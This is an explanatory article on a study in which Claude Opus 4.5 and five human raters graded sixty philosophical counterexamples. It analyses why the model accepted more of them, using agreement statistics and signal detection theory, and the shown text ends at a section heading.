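# Language models as judges of philosophical counterexamples: why they accept more than humans do, and how to calibrate them

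## Counterexamples, definitions and model judges

Conceptual analysis attempts to define a concept, such as knowledge or justice, by conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for it. Philosophers test these definitions with counterexamples, which are concrete cases that a definition classifies wrongly. People with philosophical training often disagree about whether a proposed counterexample works. Researchers now also use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to judge counterexamples. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) compared model and human judgements of sixty counterexamples. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of them, while five human raters accepted 32% on average.

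### Testing a definition

A condition is sufficient for something when meeting it is enough, and necessary when nothing qualifies without it. Pryor's *Vocabulary Describing Arguments* gives the example of having ten children, which is sufficient for being a parent but not necessary, because one child is enough. A conceptual analysis needs conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates this with the traditional definition of Cockneys as all and only people born within the sound of the Bow Bells. "All" makes such a birth sufficient, and "only" makes it necessary.

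Knowledge is harder to define. On the classical analysis, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published cases that meet all three conditions but still do not seem to be knowledge. In a simple case of the same sort, a person reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. According to the entry on *conceptual analysis* in PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, philosophers usually respond to such a case by refining the analysis until no counterexample is left. The entry adds that almost every element of this picture is controversial, though it still guides a good deal of research.

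The method goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus remarks that the chief use of money is to spare a good man from cheating anyone or dying in debt. Socrates draws from this a definition of justice as telling the truth and paying back what one has received. He then describes a man who borrows weapons from a friend of sound mind. The friend later goes mad and asks for them back. Socrates says that returning them would not be just, and Cephalus agrees. Cephalus's son Polemarchus then revises the definition to say that justice is giving each person his due, which he goes on to explain as benefiting friends and harming enemies. Socrates objects to this too, because people often mistake bad men for friends and good men for enemies.

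In *Fathers and Sons*, a commentary on this part of the dialogue, McAleer notes that Cephalus had other options. He could have insisted that returning the weapons is just, which philosophers call biting the bullet. He could also have denied that the definition has this consequence, or that a definition of justice must hold without exceptions. Anyone who meets a counterexample can give the same replies, which is one reason competent graders can reach different verdicts on it.

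### Four verdicts on a counterexample

Drucker and Mahowald turned the exchange into a repeated procedure for language models. One instance of a model proposes a counterexample to a definition, another instance repairs the definition, and the cycle repeats. Human or model graders then give each counterexample one of four verdicts. The table illustrates the verdicts with an invented definition, "A library is a building that stores books."

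| Verdict | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: definition too broad | The case falls outside the concept, but the definition includes it | A publisher's warehouse is a building that stores books, and it is not a library |
| Valid: definition too narrow | The case falls under the concept, but the definition excludes it | A van that lends books to villagers is a mobile library, and it is not a building |
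| Invalid: handled | The definition already classifies the case correctly | A town library also lends power tools; it is still a building that stores books, so the definition rightly includes it |
| Invalid: unclear | The case is confusing, unrealistic or off the point | A building holds "texts of a kind" for "certain visitors"; nobody can tell from this whether it is a library |

The definition in the borrowed weapons example is too broad. Returning the weapons pays a debt, so the act meets the definition of justice even though it isn't just.

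The human raters and Opus agreed on two easy items from Drucker and Mahowald's own material. One counterexample to the definition "A game is an activity done for fun" described a stressed professional poker player who does not enjoy playing. All five human raters and Opus accepted it, because poker is still a game. The other item challenged a definition of "neighbor" that required close proximity by describing a rural family whose nearest neighbor lives two miles away. The human raters and Opus rejected it, because closeness is relative and two miles can count as close.

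A grader therefore has to judge both how the definition classifies the case and how the case ought to be classified. The counterexample is valid only if the two judgements differ. The neighbor item was difficult because the definition's words were hard to apply, whereas the story of the weapons depends on whether returning them is just.

### Two meanings of "valid"

In logic, validity is a property of arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as deductively valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The premises need not be true, so an absurd argument can be valid: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and has true premises.

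A counterexample can be written out as an argument, as McAleer does for the case of the weapons:

1. If justice is telling the truth and paying one's debts, then returning the weapons to their deranged owner is just.
2. Returning them is not just.
3. So justice is not telling the truth and paying one's debts.

This argument has the form "if A then B; not B; so not A", which is deductively valid. But a failed counterexample can have the same form. Take the library that lends power tools. Someone could argue that if a library is a building that stores books, then this place is not a library, but it is one, so the definition is wrong. That argument is also valid, but its first premise is false because the definition does include the place. A grader who checked only the form would accept both arguments.

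When Drucker and Mahowald call a counterexample valid, they mean that it shows the definition misclassifies the case. This is closer to what logicians call soundness. Logicians also use "counterexample" for an argument that has the same form as the one being tested, but true premises and a false conclusion. Pryor uses such arguments to expose bad forms: if Socrates was a horse, he was warm-blooded; he was warm-blooded; so he was a horse.

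Researchers who study measurement use "validity" in another sense, to mean that an instrument measures what it claims to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, apply this idea to model judges. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only an irrelevant feature of a text, and change it when an edit changes the correct answer. Consistency alone is not enough, because a judge that gave the same verdict on every text would also be consistent.

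### What a model judge receives and returns

A model judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to grade a text. Researchers usually call this LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for "large language model". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes each item as having three parts: the text to rate, the instructions for rating it, and the permitted responses. The instructions often include a rubric and a few graded examples. The model writes a reply, and the researcher maps it to one of the permitted responses.

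The judge receives the definition, the proposed counterexample and the four possible verdicts, but no list of correct answers. It returns a verdict, and Opus also writes an explanation.

The main reason to use a model judge is to save labour. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it took more than 200 person-hours to grade the feedback that five language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents on software design, model judges graded 39,698 items nine times each, while two human reviewers graded 852. Similarly, in Drucker and Mahowald's study, Opus graded 3,000 counterexamples, while the human raters, who were the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy, graded sixty. Guerdan and colleagues also mention repeatability, since other researchers can rerun the same judge with the same instructions.

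Researchers use the small human sample to check whether the model's verdicts can stand in for human ones on the thousands of items that no person will read.

### Comparing a judge with human raters

Suppose a model judge and a panel of human raters grade the same 100 counterexamples, and the panel settles on one verdict for each. The figures are invented.

| | Humans accept | Humans reject | Total |
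|---|---|---|---|
| **Model accepts** | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| **Model rejects** | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The *acceptance rate* is the share of items that a judge calls valid. It is 50% for the model and 30% for the humans. The model is therefore permissive, meaning that it accepts more than the humans do on the same items, whether or not the humans are right.

*Sensitivity* is the share of the items the humans accepted that the model also accepted, which here is 25 out of 30, or 83%. *Specificity* is the share of the items the humans rejected that the model also rejected, which here is 45 out of 70, or 64%.

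Any one of these figures can mislead on its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts everything. It has perfect sensitivity, zero specificity and a 100% acceptance rate, however poor the items are. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used 14 models to judge feedback on student programs. Sensitivity was mostly above 96% and specificity typically below 25%. Overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the judges had few chances to wrongly accept it.

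Model judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, human raters marked 72% of a model's answers correct, while the model judge marked only 62% correct. The judge tended to fail answers that were accurate but underspecified. Permissiveness therefore has to be measured for each judge and task rather than assumed.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which both sides give the same verdict. In the invented table this is 25 + 45 out of 100, or 70%. That sounds respectable until one notices that a judge which rejected all 100 counterexamples would also agree with the humans 70 times. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that the raters' acceptance rates would produce by chance:

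κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Here P is the observed share of agreement and C is the share expected by chance. If the verdicts in the table were unrelated, both sides would accept 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 of the items and both would reject 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, so C is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. For the judge that rejects everything, P and C are both 0.70, so kappa is 0.

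Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. A kappa of 0.40 means that the two sides disagree 0.6 times as often as they would by chance, here 30% of the time instead of 50%.

### Agreement without an answer key

Medicine is a useful comparison because doctors can sometimes find out which verdict was right. Albert (2017), in *Biostatistics*, describes a radiologist who read 187 suspected tumours with two imaging methods. The radiologist judged 35% of them malignant using mammography and 64% using tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional method. Kappa was 0.19. These figures alone could mean that mammography was missing cancers or that tomosynthesis was raising false alarms. A pathologist's analysis showed that tomosynthesis, which had given far more positive verdicts, was more accurate, with higher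 sensitivity (69% against 36%) and specificity (83% against 78%).

Philosophical counterexamples have no independent check like a pathologist's report. If a model accepts twice as many as the human raters do, the model may be too lenient, the humans may be too strict, or both may be wrong on different cases. Sensitivity and specificity can't show which, because calculating them requires treating the human verdicts as correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They suppose that the human raters agree or that some agreed procedure has resolved their disagreements, and they treat the result as the truth. That is reasonable when the aim is to predict what human raters would say. But in the invented table, each of the 25 counterexamples that only the model accepts lowers its specificity, even if the humans were wrong to reject it.

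Kappa treats both sides the same, so it cannot show which side is at fault. Vanbelle and colleagues discuss a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. One of them calls 60% of the recordings abnormal, and the others call between 30% and 45% abnormal. Without that obstetrician, average agreement between pairs rises from 73% to 88%. These figures show which rater is unusual, but not whether that rater sees problems that do not exist or the other four miss real ones.

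Adding more model judges does not remove the difficulty. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), the model judges were consistent with one another, but each correlated only weakly (between 0.16 and 0.33) with the consensus of three human annotators. Some items also have more than one reasonable rating, as Guerdan and colleagues point out, and so may have no single correct label.

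Some philosophers, including Robert Cummins and Jonathan Weinberg, argue that nobody can calibrate intuitions about cases, so philosophers cannot rule out that quirks of human thinking distort the theories they build on them. Irikefe, in *Synthese*, argues that philosophers can resist this sceptical conclusion. If Cummins and Weinberg are right, the problem applies to the human raters' verdicts as well as the model's.

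## Five human raters and Claude grade the same sixty counterexamples

Drucker and Mahowald began with seed definitions of 20 concepts. Philosophers have written a lot about some of these, such as knowing, lying and consenting, and less about others, such as accusing, cheating, forgiving, "friend" and "expert". Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the counterexamples and the repairs.

### How the sixty items were made

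The library definition from the previous section can illustrate such a chain. Its cases are again invented.

| Round | Definition | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A library is a building that stores books | A publisher's warehouse |
| 2 | A library is a building that stores books for people to borrow | A national library where readers may consult books but not take them home |
| 3 | A library is a building that stores books for people to borrow or to read there | A café with a shelf of novels for its customers |

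Whether a counterexample is valid depends on the definition's exact wording. The warehouse is a valid counterexample to the definition in round 1, but it would not be one in round 2, because the repaired definition correctly excludes places where nobody borrows books. Graders have to read each definition closely, including any exceptions added by earlier repairs.

The sixty items came from chains without history, in which the model is given the current definition but not the earlier rounds. Drucker and Mahowald took them from iterations 1, 3 and 5, so the sample covers both early definitions and ones the model had repaired several times. Twenty concepts and three iterations make sixty combinations, enough for one item each.

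The five human raters did not see the iteration number. A rater who saw it and expected the definitions to improve might have been harder on the later counterexamples. The length of a definition was still a clue, since definitions tended to grow longer as the chains went on.

Opus graded the same sixty items. In the acceptance rates, both "valid" verdicts count as acceptance and both "invalid" verdicts as rejection, so two graders can both accept an item even if one thinks the definition is too broad and the other too narrow.

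### Acceptance and agreement

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, average of the five human raters | 32% |
| Acceptance rate, Opus | 60% |
| Disagreements between Opus and individual raters | 108 of 300 |
| Disagreements in which Opus accepted and the human rejected | 96 of 108 |
| Kappa, Opus and the human majority | 0.42 (interval 0.25 to 0.59) |
| Kappa, pairs of human raters | 0.10 to 0.38 |
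| Correlation of importance scores, Opus and humans | 0.59 |

The figure of 300 comes from comparing Opus's verdict on each of the sixty items with the verdicts of five people. Opus and the human rater disagreed in 36% of these comparisons, usually because Opus accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected. Opus accepted 36 items, and 96 of the 180 human verdicts on them were rejections, so a rater was slightly more likely to reject these items than to accept them. The raters usually agreed with Opus when it rejected the other 24 items, accepting them in only 12 of 120 verdicts.

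The 300 comparisons aren't independent, because each of Opus's verdicts is compared with those of five people. If Opus accepts a counterexample that all five reject, that single verdict produces five disagreements. Since each item can contribute at most five, the 96 disagreements must involve at least 20 items, and at most the 36 that Opus accepted. The pattern therefore comes from more than a handful of odd cases, but it still depends on a few dozen verdicts by one model.

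The human figure of 32% is also an average over raters, not the share of items that a majority accepted. An item accepted by two of the five raters counts toward the average even though the majority rejected it. Kappa in the comparison with Opus uses the majority verdict.

Opus's agreement with the human majority was 0.42, somewhat higher than the agreement between any two human raters. This doesn't show that Opus is a better grader than a trained philosopher, because a majority verdict smooths out the quirks of individual raters and so is easier to match than one person's verdicts. A fairer test would compare each human rater, and Opus, with the majority of the other four human raters. The interval around 0.42 is also wide, and its lower part overlaps with the range for human pairs.

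The human raters often disagreed with each other. If two people each accepted 32% of sixty items and their verdicts were unrelated, they would disagree on about 26. A kappa of 0.38 would lower that to about 16, and a kappa of 0.10 only to about 24. Some of the variation between pairs may be noise, because sixty items are too few to measure any one pair's agreement precisely. But even the best-matched pair often gave different verdicts, so the "human standard" in this experiment pools opinions that frequently conflicted.

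The human and Opus importance scores had a moderate correlation of 0.59. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relation. The correlation would be the same if Opus had scored every item one point higher, so Opus can share much of the humans' sense of which counterexamples are better while accepting far more of them.

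A similar difference in leniency has turned up in medicine. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges' and clinicians' ratings of whether 50 answers handled uncertainty appropriately. All four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician, although the study warns against treating the judges' rates as universal upper bounds.

### Easy cases and harder ones

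The human raters and Opus agreed on the poker player and the rural neighbor from the previous section. Other cases depend more on the exact definition and on how the grader understands the concept. One of the paper's examples is whether the remark "You left the milk out again" is an accusation. Drucker and Mahowald tracked four elements that appeared in some of the model's definitions of accusing but not in others: attributing responsibility, identifying wrongdoing, demanding accountability, and direct assertion. The remark clearly attributes responsibility. But taken literally, it only reports that someone left the milk out and had done so before. The speaker does not say that this was wrong or ask for an apology.

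Suppose a definition of accusation requires the speaker to assert directly that someone did wrong, and the counterexample is a remark that only implies it. A grader who hears the remark as an accusation will find the definition too narrow and accept the counterexample, while a grader who hears only a grumble will think the definition rightly excludes the remark and reject the counterexample. If the definition instead allows a speaker to imply the wrongdoing, the first grader also has reason to reject the counterexample, because the definition now covers the remark.

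Make-believe, another of the paper's examples, can raise the same difficulty for definitions of a game. Children who pretend to be pirates may have no fixed rules and no way to win. Their play refutes a definition that requires fixed rules or a way to win only if make-believe is a game and not some other kind of play. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far "game" can be defined. As Drucker and Mahowald note, Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games share only overlapping "family resemblances", while Bernard Suits defended a definition.

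In both examples, two competent graders can understand the case and the definition and still reach different verdicts. Some of the 108 disagreements may be of this kind, and others may be mistakes by Opus or a human rater, but the totals do not separate the two.

Opus wrote out explanations for its verdicts, whereas the human raters gave only short verdicts. The explanations help a reader follow how Opus might have reached its conclusion and spot a misreading of the definition. They can also make Opus's side of a disagreement look better argued than it is, because the human side has less text. A fair review of the disputed items would need human reasons of similar length.

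### One judge, grading its own model's work

Opus was the only model judge in the comparison, so its 60% is weak evidence about model judges in general. Models can differ widely in how strictly they apply the same standard. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had three models judge whether criteria for grading moral reasoning, written by 14 AI models, were general enough to apply broadly. GPT-5.4 passed 75% of the criteria written by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 79% and Kimi K2.5 passed 95%. Kimi was the most lenient judge for all 14 sources and GPT-5.4 was the strictest, with gaps of 16 to 30 percentage points between them.

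The gap between Opus and the human average on counterexamples was 28 points. The figures on moral grading criteria come from a different task, so they cannot predict how GPT-5.4 or Kimi would grade the sixty items. But they show that switching from one model judge to another can change an acceptance rate by about as much as switching from humans to Opus did here.

Opus wrote the counterexamples it graded and the repaired definitions they targeted. Drucker and Mahowald also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help generate the concepts. A model that produces a case as a counterexample may, for the same reasons, accept it as one when grading.

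Some evidence of this consistency comes from simpler tasks. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including Opus 4.5, to produce examples of a concept and then judge whether their own examples fit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Opus scored 0.91 when asked for examples and 0.74 when asked for non-examples. But consistency did not guarantee accuracy, since in a medical test the more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of the mistakes that physicians had identified.

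Opus rejected 40% of the items in the counterexample study, so it did not simply approve its own model's work. It might still have rejected more if a person or another company's model had written them. To test this, researchers would need to add counterexamples from other authors, matched for quality, and see whether the gap between Opus and the human raters changed.

### Sixty items and five raters

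Sixty items are enough to show a large difference between Opus and this panel, but not to measure it precisely. If the sixty were a simple random sample of similar counterexamples, an approximate 95% interval for Opus's acceptance rate would run from 47% to 71%. The sample is also too small to show which concepts are hardest to judge, because with about three items per concept, one disputed case could make a concept look especially difficult.

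Two of the five raters, Drucker and Mahowald, designed the study. They had thought at length about what makes a counterexample succeed, and they knew that a model had written these. This could have made them stricter than other philosophers, or just more careful. The three graduate students make the panel depend less on their views, but five people are still a small sample of philosophical opinion. A different panel might have accepted noticeably more or less than 32% of the counterexamples, especially since these raters disagreed so much.

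The sixty items have no answer key. When Opus accepts an item that four people reject, the item is probably a poor counterexample if the four read the definition correctly, but Opus may be right if they overlooked a clause in a long definition.

Claude Opus 4.5 is also no longer near the frontier. It ranked second of 148 models on overall capability when Anthropic released it on November 24, 2025, but has since fallen to 65th of 248, according to *Claude Opus 4.5*, its entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's model database. Anthropic's later models include Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's announcement, describes Opus 5 as "much stronger at verifying its work". Its examples are mostly software and office tasks, where a program often either runs or fails.

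As of early December 2026, the rating experiment had no known replication, and no later model was known to have been tested on the same task. A more capable judge might notice more often when a definition already handles the counterexample. It could still accept more counterexamples than the human raters do if it counts more things as accusations or games.

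## Separating a low acceptance threshold from poor discernment

A judge may accept more counterexamples than human raters do for two reasons. Its acceptance threshold may be low, so that it accepts even counterexamples it doesn't rate highly. Or its discernment may be poor, so that it often mistakes bad counterexamples for good ones.

Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge rank ten counterexamples in the same order. The strict judge accepts the best three and the lenient judge accepts the best six, so they disagree only about three items that the lenient judge accepts. A careless judge might also accept six but pick them at random, accepting on average about two of the best three and four of the other seven. The lenient and careless judges have the same acceptance rate, but only the lenient one would end up with the best three by becoming stricter.

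Language models can have very different thresholds but similar discernment. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models deciding whether a request called for an external tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini were almost equally accurate, scoring 0.65 and 0.64 on a measure that gives equal weight to requests that need the tool and requests that don't. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most requests, including many that did not need it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that replacing one model judge with another changed accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average and leniency by 23.2.

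A correlation between two raters' scores does not show whether one rater scores higher overall. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam 30 points above the human reference on a scale of 0 to 1,000, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. The correlation of 0.59 between Opus's importance scores and those of the human raters is therefore consistent with Opus having a low acceptance threshold, but does not show that it has one.

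### The 300 comparisons as a table

Drucker and Mahowald publish enough figures to arrange the 300 comparisons between Opus and individual raters in a table.

| | Human accepts | Human rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus accepts** | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| **Opus rejects** | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| **Total** | 96 | 204 | 300 |

The paper does not report this table or the figures below, which are calculated from its numbers. If the human verdicts are the standard, Opus's sensitivity is 84 out of 96, or 87.5%, and its specificity is 108 out of 204, or 52.9%. Opus therefore accepted most of what a human rater accepted, but also nearly half of what a human rater rejected. Opus and the human raters agreed in 192 of 300 comparisons, or 64%. Their acceptance rates would produce 46.4% agreement by chance, so kappa for the pooled table is about 0.33.

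The published figures also determine how many items each human rater accepted. For four of the five raters, only one count fits both the rater's agreement with Opus and the corresponding kappa. For the other rater two counts fit, but only one gives the overall total of 96 acceptances. The five raters accepted 12, 25, 13, 23 and 23 of the sixty items, or between 20% and 42%. These counts reproduce all the published kappas except that of one human pair, which comes out at 0.37 instead of 0.36. Even the most lenient rater accepted far fewer items than Opus, so one or two unusually strict raters cannot explain the gap.

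### How unequal acceptance rates affect kappa

Two judges with different acceptance rates cannot agree on everything. If a human accepts 32% of the items and Opus accepts 60%, they must disagree on at least 28%, even if Opus accepts every item the human accepts, so they can agree on at most 72%. The agreement expected by chance at these rates is 46.4%, so kappa can be at most (0.72 − 0.464) / (1 − 0.464), or about 0.48. The pooled kappa of 0.33 is about two thirds of that maximum.

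In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting this maximum alongside kappa. In their example, two veterinary ophthalmologists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, but kappa was only 0.18. It could not have exceeded 0.41, given how many dogs each examiner passed.

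Unequal acceptance rates also complicate the comparison between Opus and the human raters. The next table averages the published figures over the ten human-human pairs and over the five human-Opus pairs. Chance agreement is calculated from the acceptance rates worked out above.

| Average over pairs | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Correlation of importance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 68% | 56% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
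| Human with Opus | 64% | 46% | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Human raters agreed with each other slightly more often than with Opus, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is higher between humans and Opus. Two people who each reject about two thirds of the items will often reject the same ones even if their verdicts are unrelated. Opus accepts more than half, so it would match a human less often by chance. Human pairs agreed 12 percentage points more often than chance, out of a possible 44, while Opus and a human agreed 18 points more often, out of a possible 54.

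Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, treat this behaviour as a defect of kappa. They compare pairs of raters, with each pair agreeing on 60 of 100 cases. When each rater accepts 60 cases, kappa is 0.17. When one accepts 60 and the other only 30, kappa rises to 0.26, although one would expect a measure of agreement to be higher for raters with equal acceptance rates. The higher kappa for Opus is therefore weak evidence that its judgements are closer to the human raters' than theirs are to each other's. A better comparison needs to measure the acceptance threshold separately.

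### Measuring the threshold and discernment

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of a judge's acceptance threshold and discernment. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for example whether a listener can hear a faint tone against background noise. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the theory assumes each item gives the judge some amount of evidence, which for a counterexample could be how convincing it seems. The judge accepts every item whose evidence exceeds a threshold.

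Good and bad items produce two overlapping bell curves of evidence. The further apart the curves are, the better the judge can distinguish good items from bad ones. The threshold is the amount of evidence the judge requires to accept an item, and lowering it makes the judge accept more good items and more bad ones. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a study of juries in which instructions about "reasonable doubt" changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they could tell the guilty from the innocent.

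The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate H is another name for sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of bad items that the judge accepts, is 1 minus specificity. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, because half of the curve lies below its centre, and z(0.84) is about 1, because 84% lies below a point one standard deviation higher. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), and the threshold, written c, are then:

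d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell good items from bad ones. A c of 0 means the threshold lies midway between the two curves, and a negative c means the judge leans toward accepting. Psychologists usually call d′ "sensitivity", which is easy to confuse with the hit rate.

For Opus, H is 0.875 and F is 96 out of 204, or 0.471. The z values are 1.15 and −0.07, so d′ is 1.15 + 0.07, or about 1.2, and c is −½ (1.15 − 0.07), or about −0.5. Opus could distinguish, imperfectly, the items a human rater would accept from those the rater would reject, and it leaned clearly towards accepting.

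The same calculation works for the human raters if each person's verdicts serve in turn as the standard for the other four. Raters accepted 49% of the items that another rater accepted and 24% of the items that another rater rejected, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about +0.4.

| Judge, compared with individual human raters | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | 49% | 24% | 0.7 | +0.4 |
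| Opus | 87.5% | 47% | 1.2 | −0.5 |

On these figures, Opus was at least as discerning as a typical human rater but had a much lower acceptance threshold. Its advantage in d′ may be partly noise, since all the comparisons use the same sixty items. The importance scores suggest near equality, with average correlations of 0.44 and 0.42. But neither measure suggests that Opus accepted more counterexamples because it was worse at telling which ones the human raters would find convincing.

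A shift in threshold can easily look like a change in discernment, as research on human reasoning shows. For about three decades, psychologists reported that people were better at distinguishing logically valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable. They had compared differences between acceptance rates, which can change when only the threshold moves. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) used signal detection theory to reanalyse 22 studies with 993 participants. Overall, believability did not affect how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, although it did for some groups of participants.

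### What the calculation assumes

The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, d′ can change when the threshold moves, even though the overlap between the curves stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no verdicts cannot test this assumption. The published validity verdicts are yes-or-no, so the d′ of 1.2 depends on an unverified assumption about how convincing the counterexamples seemed to Opus.

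Pooling the five human raters adds another difficulty, because the theory requires each item to be either good or bad. In the pooled table, a counterexample that two people accepted and three rejected counts as good twice and as bad three times. The raters also had different thresholds, which can distort the result. Trippas and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary people, one strict and one lenient, who both have a d′ of 1. Averaging their hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of only 0.76.

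Comparing Opus with one rater at a time avoids the pooling. These figures are also calculations from the published agreement rates.

| Human rater | Items the rater accepted | Of these, accepted by Opus | Items the rater rejected | Of these, accepted by Opus | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 48 | 25 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 25 | 21 | 35 | 15 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 47 | 24 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
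| 4 | 23 | 19 | 37 | 17 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 23 | 21 | 37 | 15 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

Opus leaned towards accepting items whichever rater served as the standard, so the negative threshold is not a result of pooling the raters. The differences in d′ are less reliable. For example, Opus rejected only one item that rater 1 accepted, and a different verdict on that item would change the d′ estimate considerably.

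Dong and colleagues note that a threshold estimated from yes-or-no labels, such as c, also depends on the mix of examples in the test. The sixty counterexamples came from the first half of each chain, where Opus found more valid ones. A sample with a larger share of hopeless counterexamples could give a different c even if Opus judged every item the same way. The c of −0.5 is therefore not comparable with thresholds from other tasks.

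The threshold depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) reached this conclusion by measuring c and d′ in language models under different prompts. Changing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average, while d′ changed by only 0.16 and in no consistent direction. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the material shown to 14 model judges could lower their average threshold without clearly changing their discernment. Opus might have accepted more or fewer of the sixty items if the instructions had been worded differently.

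### Opus and the human majority

Drucker and Mahowald report 68% agreement between Opus and the human majority, and a kappa of 0.42. The 68% must be 41 agreements out of 60, since no other count out of 60 rounds to it.

Only one table fits these figures and Opus's 36 acceptances. Since Opus and the majority agreed on 41 items, the majority must have accepted an odd number of items, at least 17. If it accepted 17, kappa is 0.417, which rounds to the published value. Kappa drops to 0.410 at 19 acceptances and falls further as the number rises.

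| | Majority accepts | Majority rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus accepts** | 17 | 19 | 36 |
| **Opus rejects** | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| **Total** | 17 | 43 | 60 |

Opus accepted all 17 items that the human majority accepted, and 19 of the 43 that the human majority rejected. If Opus had picked its 36 items at random, it would have included about 10 of the 17 on average, and all 17 only about once in 45,000 tries. Humans cast 12 votes to accept items that Opus rejected, and all 12 were minority votes.

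The strict and lenient judges produced this same pattern in the example of ten ranked counterexamples. The lenient judge accepts every item the strict judge accepts, so they disagree only on items that the lenient judge accepts and the strict judge rejects. The kappa of 0.42 is the highest possible for two judges who accept 17 and 36 of 60 items, so Opus could have agreed more with the majority only by accepting fewer items.

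A hit rate of 100% makes d′ impossible to calculate directly, because z(1) is infinite. A common remedy, described by Stanislaw and Todorov, is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of good and bad items. The hit rate becomes 17.5 out of 18 and the false-alarm rate 19.5 out of 44, which gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about −0.9. Discernment looks better than in the pooled table because a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's. The d′ is still a rough figure, because Opus could miss as many as 16% of good items in a larger sample and still have missed none of these 17.

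Between 19 and 25 of the 95 human verdicts on the 19 disputed items were acceptances, so these were not simply the items that humans accepted least often. Only this range fits all the figures, because the ten human pairs agreed in 406 of their 600 comparisons, which limits how the 96 human acceptances can be spread over the items.

| Items | Number | Share of human verdicts that were acceptances |
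|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Opus and the majority | 17 | 69% to 76% |
| Accepted by Opus, rejected by the majority | 19 | 20% to 26% |
| Rejected by Opus and the majority | 24 | 10% |

Even among the counterexamples that most human raters rejected, Opus tended to accept those with more human support. This is further evidence that Opus shares much of the raters' ranking but has a lower threshold for acceptance. Still, only about one rater in four or five accepted the counterexamples on which Opus and the majority disagreed, so many of these were not borderline cases that a small change in the panel would have reversed.

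A low threshold therefore explains the gap between 60% and 32% better than poor discernment does, at least as a description of the verdicts. The low threshold could reflect a general readiness to say yes, but Opus could also find more counterexamples convincing because it reads some definitions more literally or understands some concepts more broadly. And since the human majority can be wrong, some of the 19 disputed items may be good counterexamples.

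### Whether a stricter Opus would agree more

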